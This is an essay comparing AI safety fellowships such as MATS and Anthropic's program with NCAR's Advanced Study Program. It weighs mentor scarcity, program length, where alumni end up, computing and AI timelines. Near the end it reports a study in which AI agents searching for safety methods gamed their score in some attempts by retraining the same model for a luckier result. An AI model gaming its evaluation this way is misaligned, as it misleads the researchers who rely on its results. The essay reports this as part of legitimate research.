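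MATS accepted 27 percent of the people who applied to mentor its winter 2026 cohort, down from 100 percent in summer 2022. It has enough volunteers but is short of mentors it considers good enough. It could relax that standard if it thought fellows with average mentors would still do useful work.

Others think there are too few jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with people who hire or place them. One organization received 670 applications for a single job. Another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. Yet some jobs stay vacant for months because employers would rather leave them empty than hire the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

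The number of applications per job makes the competition look worse than it is. If 1,000 people each apply for 67 of the same 100 jobs, each job gets 670 applications, even though there are only ten people for every job. The interviewees' experience is also a weak guide to the prospects of a young researcher leaving MATS. Most of them had contacted the interviewers after an earlier article, which probably attracted people frustrated by their job search, and many wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications.

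Employers also complained that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés when an interviewer called, and that some with impressive records did badly in trial work. Several applicants said the tests measure the wrong things. Five people on the hiring side described questions that favored applicants who had attended the right events or knew the field's vocabulary. Several people had told a public health official that government employees were too rigid for AI work, although her job had mostly involved working on new problems with too little information.

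The two sides are partly describing different people. The field has many beginners, few people who can supervise them, and a good number of experienced outsiders whom employers don't know how to judge. If that is right, the shortage of supervisors limits both fellowships and jobs, because a nonprofit can't hire five beginners without someone to direct their work.

### Whether the fellowships feed the AI companies

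Many people in the field worry that training programs supply staff to the companies building the systems they fear. One reader made the most sweeping version of this criticism in the discussion under Coefficient Giving's case for its grants, arguing that early efforts to make people worry about AI led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the reader thought, those efforts had probably done much more harm than good.

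The Coefficient Giving employee replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the research and public concern that came with them. She thinks the world would face the same dangers with less preparation if the movement had never existed. She also expects new programs to speed up AI much less than the early ones might have, because so much other money and talent now goes into the industry. That seems right about each additional engineer, but it doesn't settle whether the early efforts did more harm than good.

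In reply, a MATS staff member wrote that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job (one meant to make AI more powerful). If 80 percent of all alumni work in safety, about 10 percent, or some 50 people, would work in capabilities and another 10 percent would do something else.

Another participant in the discussion used invented figures to explain why even a less favorable ratio might be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program trains 1,000 people who divide equally between the two. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, or 7 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of 10. With MATS's 8 to 1 split in favor of safety, there would be about 5.4.

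This calculation assumes that the ratio is what matters. But if the extra 500 capabilities researchers brought dangerous systems closer by a year, safety researchers would have one year less to work, and the better ratio might not make up for it. The MATS employee guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but said the number could be 10. Nobody has measured the actual number, and a program with an 8 to 1 ratio would look good under either estimate.

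The critics mainly object to what counts as a safety job. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use but also easier to sell. One participant argued that methods that work on today's models could speed up AI development without helping to control much more powerful systems. On that view, some of MATS's eight safety researchers should be counted on the other side of the ratio.

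Another participant suggested judging a program by where it sends people. He distrusts programs that move them into jobs where the incentives favor building more powerful AI, and likes those that place them in jobs where their main task is to help others understand what is happening. MATS says fellows in its Anthropic group often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic gave full-time jobs to more than 40 percent of the fellows in its own program. If that figure is accurate, the fellowship is partly a way to evaluate and hire staff, which is normal for a company but a different purpose from enlarging an independent field.

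Some in the field see no harm in people joining the companies. In an older exchange under *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, one reader argued that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work at OpenAI, the more each one who did would matter. Another replied that junior employees had almost no power to change the company, and that their presence helped it answer critics who questioned its commitment to safety. Both arguments could be right about different jobs, because a senior researcher who can delay a release has more influence than a new recruit.

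Another complaint is that Anthropic has hired so many experienced safety researchers that universities and nonprofits have trouble finding any. Houghton and Neiburger made the same objection to the planned NCAR in 1958. MATS can't help much with this directly, since most of its fellows are near the start of their careers. It may also have fewer places to offer if a company hires one of its mentors.

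### Short projects and independent researchers

A twelve-week project chosen by a mentor can teach someone to run experiments and write up the results. It is less clear whether it teaches them to find their own research problems, a skill that NCAR's founders and its current staff both thought important.

In 2025 MATS accepted fellows into its extension mainly on their mentor's endorsement and blind reviews of their research plans, and from then on expected them to work with high autonomy. Alumni who founded organizations are the best evidence that some do. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023, decided that deception by AI systems was the most serious problem and that nobody was testing for it, and founded Apollo Research to test for it.

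But Hobbhahn had been preparing for AI safety work since 2015 and already had a grant for it in 2022, so MATS did not have to turn him into an independent thinker. He has said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, another group that came out of the program, gave a more modest estimate. He thought someone would probably have developed Timaeus's line of research anyway, but that MATS had accelerated it by more than a year.

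Founders are a small share of the alumni. For the other 90 percent, a useful measure would be how many have published a paper on a problem they chose, without their mentor as a co-author. MATS's publication and citation totals don't separate those papers from ones a mentor designed. Anthropic reports that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, but that figure doesn't separate them either. A copy of the program description in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* applies the figure to only one earlier cohort.

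Mentors' ratings don't help much here either. MATS found that the four qualities it asks mentors to rate nearly always rise and fall together, so a high rating mostly means the mentor was impressed. The closest thing to a follow-up on independence was a survey and interviews with 18 fellows in 2024, about five months after their extensions began or ended. That is too few people to show how often it works.

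AI may change what employers want. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd described three types of researcher. "Connectors" define new lines of research, "iterators" develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers" help teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, and a short project with a mentor is a good way to train them. Kidd thinks this demand is beginning to change as organizations grow and AI programs take over more of the coding.

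One reader of Coefficient Giving's case guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and he would already spend less on beginners. The Coefficient Giving employee replied that many people, including some university students, had done useful work within a year of getting involved. Both agree that programs for high school students are harder to justify if powerful AI arrives soon. The case for a quick fellowship is stronger for people who already have research experience, but so is the case for letting them choose the problem.

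## What AI safety programs could take from NCAR

The AI safety program that most resembles the Advanced Study Program (ASP) is a new residency at MATS, which opened for applications in August 2026 and will take its first residents in early 2027. It will offer up to 30 places a year, each lasting 6 to 24 months, and residents will pursue their own research agendas. One track suits trained researchers who want to move into AI safety, including professors on sabbatical and recent PhDs who don't want an ordinary postdoc. It would have been a good fit for Gerald North, who became a climate scientist during a sabbatical in Boulder.

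Writers who compare AI safety with climate science have mostly focused on politics and public opinion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) applies lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to a machine-learning conference. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on climate campaigning, and Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends patiently building organizations that can influence policy.

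The closest comparison on training, *New report early field growth* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), covers other fields. It summarizes case studies of young fields and movements, including bioethics and American geriatrics, and concludes that fellowships, centers, professorships and workshops often work. The full version, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, adds that fields differ in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort and how much from outside events. AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* credits the Second World War and the Cold War with the rapid growth of meteorology, so it would be easy to give NCAR's programs too much credit for the field's growth.

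### Who appoints the fellow

ASP appoints its fellows itself, so a fellow can change topic without asking a project leader. This gives fellows practice at choosing research problems, a skill that AI safety employers have trouble finding. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They described research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and decide how much to attempt, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Most of the technical organizations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A fellow who carries out a mentor's plan gets little practice at starting their own research.

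The evidence that independence itself helps is weak. North found his own problem and solved it within a year, but he is one person. The studies of medical fellowships found gains of a few percentage points, and they can't separate the benefit of running a project from the benefit of winning an award.

Mentors are the main obstacle. Those at MATS volunteer their time and expect to choose whom they work with, so a program that appointed fellows first might not find hosts for all of them. NCAR has less trouble finding hosts because it employs them. An AI safety program could pay some mentors for their time, and could give independence only to people who have already finished a research project and need less supervision. MATS does the second in its residency, where residents get advice on important decisions instead of working on a mentor's project.

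### Two years

Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A two-year fellowship leaves time to start another project if the first fails. But nobody has compared ASP with a one-year version, so the evidence for two years in particular is little more than NCAR's long use of that term.

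Some of the same employers wanted a much shorter trial of four weeks, so they could assess four or five times as many candidates. That would help them find people who are already good, but four weeks is too short to make anyone much better.

Long fellowships also take more mentor time per fellow. If 100 mentors can each supervise two fellows at a time, they would train 100 people a year with two-year appointments, or 600 with three 12-week cohorts a year. The two-year fellowship would then produce more future mentors only if its fellows were more than six times as likely to become mentors. But many MATS fellows stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. If the average stay were a year, the same mentors would train 200 people a year, and two-year fellows would need to be only slightly more than twice as likely to become mentors. That seems achievable, though no program has followed its fellows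 long enough to check.

### A cohort that meets

MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI already run cohorts, as NCAR does, and MATS adds regular seminars. The evidence that cohorts produce lasting collaborations is weak. The closest randomized trial tested one-week sessions and found no evident growth in researchers' networks.

Two details of ASP's version are still worth borrowing. Its fellows overlap with those appointed the year before, so newcomers can learn from people who recently made the same mistakes. MATS's 12-week fellows arrive and leave together, so only those on extensions can advise the next group in person. ASP also asks speakers to explain why they chose a problem and how they will approach it, whether or not they have results.

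The emphasis on plans may become more useful as AI systems improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams at the company used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Colleagues reported that coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) were very good at this kind of troubleshooting. If fellows also take their technical questions to agents, they will need each other more for advice on what to study. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write.

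A review every two weeks would mean six meetings in a MATS program. They would take time from a short project, but a fellow who learned at the second one that the plan couldn't work would save more time than all six took.

### Outsiders

NCAR recruited physicists and mathematicians partly because too few people were entering meteorology. AI safety has no shortage of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish the field's research fellowships this year, and puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3 percent. That rate comes from unpublished research, but MATS's acceptance rate of 5.7 percent is not much higher.

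The review concludes that new programs would be most useful if they recruited more senior people. NCAR has a reputation for attracting young physicists, but its experience offers some support for this conclusion, since North was eight years past his doctorate and had taught for most of that time. A physics professor who moves into AI safety has probably supervised students and judged whether their projects were feasible. The review also identifies research managers as especially hard to find, and notes that a good one needn't be a great researcher.

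MATS is open to technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and to people from national security and other policy work. Getting them hired afterwards is harder. The employers MATS interviewed rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, which favors people already in the field. A fellowship gives outsiders that reference, which may be its greatest value to people with experience in other fields.

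The interviewees suggested a standard evaluation form covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS mentors already rate fellows on several qualities, and fellows who score high on one nearly always score high on the others, so a longer form might add little. An employer would probably learn more from a paragraph on what the fellow did when a project went wrong.

To guard against outsiders who continue their old work under a new name, a program can ask applicants what they would stop doing.

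### Visits in both directions

According to ESWN's *NCAR Advanced Study Program, Faculty Fellowship*, NCAR's faculty fellowships bring professors to NCAR and send NCAR scientists to universities, with preference for early-career professors and UCAR's member universities. The evidence that they work is anecdotal, but Mike Wallace's year in Boulder shows how such a visit can help people at the center as well as the visitor.

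In AI safety, Constellation's Visiting Fellowship covers half of this. It brings researchers from universities, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and governments to Berkeley for three to six months to continue their own work. Constellation pays for their travel, housing, meals and office space.

Sending safety researchers to universities might be more useful, because universities have the experienced supervisors with time for students that AI safety lacks. A safety researcher who spent a semester in a computer science department could suggest thesis topics to five students. Their professors would do most of the weekly supervision, and the researcher could advise remotely after going home. One visit could then start as many projects as a year of mentoring in Berkeley.

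Universities may be slow to take this up. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which covers AI policy, describes a field that moves too fast for six-year doctorates and peer review. Another objection is that mentors are scarce and a semester is a long time to lose one. NCAR's 1965 scheme also allowed shorter trips of up to six weeks a year, which would be a sensible place to start.

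People who work on AI policy need visits to government more than to universities. MATS's interviewees thought newcomers learn how agencies and legislatures work mainly by working in them, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

### Equipment

NCAR's planners expected aircraft and large computers to attract scientists, and the equipment did attract some. But North, the clearest case of a fellow who changed fields, did his calculations on paper.

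Companies own the equipment that AI researchers most want. In the Transformer article, the researcher David Krueger describes a widespread feeling that people must work in industry to study the most advanced models. But access varies inside the companies, according to the article, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

Programs outside the AI companies can still offer a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner did most of their experiments on small public models, training them for about half an hour at a time on a single processor. But they worked within Anthropic's fellowship program, and in one experiment they trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which an outside center could not have done without Anthropic's help.

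MATS now gives each technical fellow up to $16,000 a month for computing. If all 120 fellows in each of three cohorts a year spent the maximum, the total would be about $16 million, roughly half of what UCAR spends on NCAR's supercomputing center. Pooling part of that money would pay for a shared cluster and for engineers to maintain common code. The employers MATS interviewed asked for this because few fellows have worked on a large codebase with other people. But fellows would have to queue for a shared cluster, and it would be less flexible than individual budgets, so a program would do better to pool only part of the money.

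### A public sponsor and a neutral center

For most of its history, NCAR could plan years ahead because one public agency paid for it. The attempt to break up NCAR shows the danger of relying on a single funder. AI safety already has a similar problem, though its dominant funder is private. MATS credits Coefficient Giving and two other donors with making its next programs possible.

A public sponsor could also require open publication, and it wouldn't sell the systems that fellows test. But no program should rely on a public sponsor alone. Several sponsors would each have their own priorities, and reporting to all of them would be tedious, but the program could survive losing one. The part of NCAR's arrangement most worth copying is its separate manager, UCAR. Because UCAR belongs to universities rather than to the government, it could go to court when the government turned against the center.

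Whoever pays for the center, rival institutions must be willing to use it. NCAR managed its rivalry with the universities by treating them as its main customer and taking on work they could hardly do alone, according to Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences*. An AI safety center could similarly run tests that compare models from different companies, which no single company is well placed to run fairly. Constellation comes closest to being neutral, but it is a private organization that selects its visitors, and it hosts OpenAI's fellows.

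Small collaborations may be a better starting point for AI safety than a center. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* proposes that the field grow into a large scientific enterprise out of such collaborations, between groups with different expertise. NCAR also began with cooperation among university departments, two years before it had a director.

### Jobs, pay and secrecy

NCAR's early fellows finished their fellowships while universities were opening new departments. AI safety fellows depend more on companies and nonprofits for jobs. MATS reports that 75 percent of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, compared with the 80 percent it reported for those who graduated before 2025. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* claims over 80 percent for Astra's first cohort, with jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes.

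That rate would be hard to keep up. If three quarters of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 finishing fellows were to get such jobs, the field would need 1,500 to 1,900 openings in one year. The actual need is lower, because some people attend several programs and others already have jobs. But the employers MATS interviewed can't take many beginners, since each senior researcher can supervise only a few. A two-year fellowship could become a place to wait for a job, as postdocs have in many sciences.

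Higher pay draws AI researchers toward companies, a problem NCAR never had to deal with. In the 1950s meteorologists and physicists with doctorates earned the same, so someone who left Boulder for a university gave up little. AI companies pay even their temporary fellows more than twice ASP's rate. A program that gives people two independent years may be preparing them for company jobs whose pay universities and nonprofits can't match.

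Some of those jobs are useful for safety. MATS's report describes work on production models that outsiders can't study, such as reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. But people in these jobs may be unable to publish and don't usually train students, so a fellow who goes to a company will find it much harder to pass on what she knows to people she has never met than one who goes to a university. Programs already have to allow for unpublished work when they choose people. MATS tells residency applicants that its strongest candidates include people whose best work is confidential, unpublished or outside traditional research roles. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect their fellows to produce something that can be made public, and every program could require this during the fellowship.

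### How long training should take

North became head of a university department two decades after his sabbatical in Boulder. A program that counts on its fellows becoming senior assumes the field will still need them then. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI systems will be able to do most of a researcher's job.

OpenAI, at the fast end, aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. A MATS fellow who starts in January 2027 will finish in April, eleven months before that date, or a few weeks after it with a year's extension. In March 2028, a resident who started a two-year term in January 2027 would still have ten months left, and someone who wins an ASP fellowship in the current round would have about nineteen.

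The target is OpenAI's plan for its own product, and the company could miss it. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has already met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days. But someone had to step in on more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information, a technology news site, that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. The site expected human internships at OpenAI to be scarce.

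Chen and his colleagues tested AI agents on safety research. They chose ten faults in models, such as flattering users or lying, and set five agents to work on each. An agent read the literature, proposed a way of training the fault out of a small model, tried it, saw the score and posted the result for the other agents. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each agent, the agents cost $128 for that time, excluding processors, compared with $1,200 for a researcher who used the full eight hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

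Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the humans. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. The result also covers only faults that people already know how to measure, since a new kind of failure has no score for an agent to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. People would also have to watch for cheating, which was found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

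A short fellowship with an assigned project mainly teaches people to run experiments toward a known goal, which is what the agents did well. If agents keep improving at this rate, there is little point in spending three months teaching beginners that skill. The employers MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They also find that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they can recognize badly designed code that juniors often accept. On the fast view, money should go mostly to existing mentors, for research managers and computing, and to experienced outsiders who need a few months to move into AI safety.

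A program that expects AI to develop slowly should do nearly the opposite and fund new people for long enough to choose a problem, get it wrong and try again. Two years of training takes up only 10 percent of a twenty-year horizon, compared with 40 percent of a five-year one, and fellows do research while they train. Because mentors start out as beginners, a field that stopped training beginners would also be short of mentors for much longer. If companies replace their interns with agents, fellowships may become one of the few places where a beginner can learn to judge research by doing it.

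AI companies and governments also have some control over the pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A slowdown would give fellows more time to become useful, though it wouldn't bring back the junior work that agents can already do.

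A program could avoid relying on one forecast of AI progress by guaranteeing two years' pay and reviewing the fellow's problem every few months, much as ASP does in the first three months. If AI agents became able to do the work midway through the fellowship, the fellow could move to a question the agents handled badly. Independence is therefore more valuable if AI advances quickly, because a fellow tied to a mentor's project would have to finish it or renegotiate. A two-year guarantee costs more than a series of short contracts, but few people would leave a permanent job or move to another country for six months at a time.

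Research managers and experienced outsiders should come first, because they are useful on either view. They do good work soon and increase the number of beginners the field can train. How much to spend on beginners after that depends on how likely a funder thinks the slow view is.

| Feature of NCAR's programs | Strength of the evidence | AI safety programs now | Main objection | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
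| The program appoints the fellow | Weak | Mentors usually choose fellows and often projects | Volunteer mentors may not host people they didn't choose | Copy for people with research experience |
| Two years | Weak | 12 weeks, often with 6 to 12 months more; a new residency of up to 24 months | Mentors are scarce and AI may change the work first | Copy, with frequent reviews of the problem |
| A cohort that meets | Weak | Nearly universal | Takes time from short projects | Already copied; add overlapping groups and talks about plans |
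| Recruits from other sciences | One strong case | Open to outsiders, but many fellows are junior | The field already has too many applicants | Copy for senior people |
| Visits both ways | Anecdotal | Mostly visits to Berkeley | Takes mentors away from their fellows | Copy, starting with short trips to universities |
| Shared equipment | Moderate for attracting people, weak for changing careers | Separate computing budgets | Companies own the most advanced models | Copy in part, with a shared cluster and code |
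| One public sponsor | Mixed | Mainly private donors and companies | A single sponsor can withdraw | Seek public money, but from several sponsors and under a separate manager |
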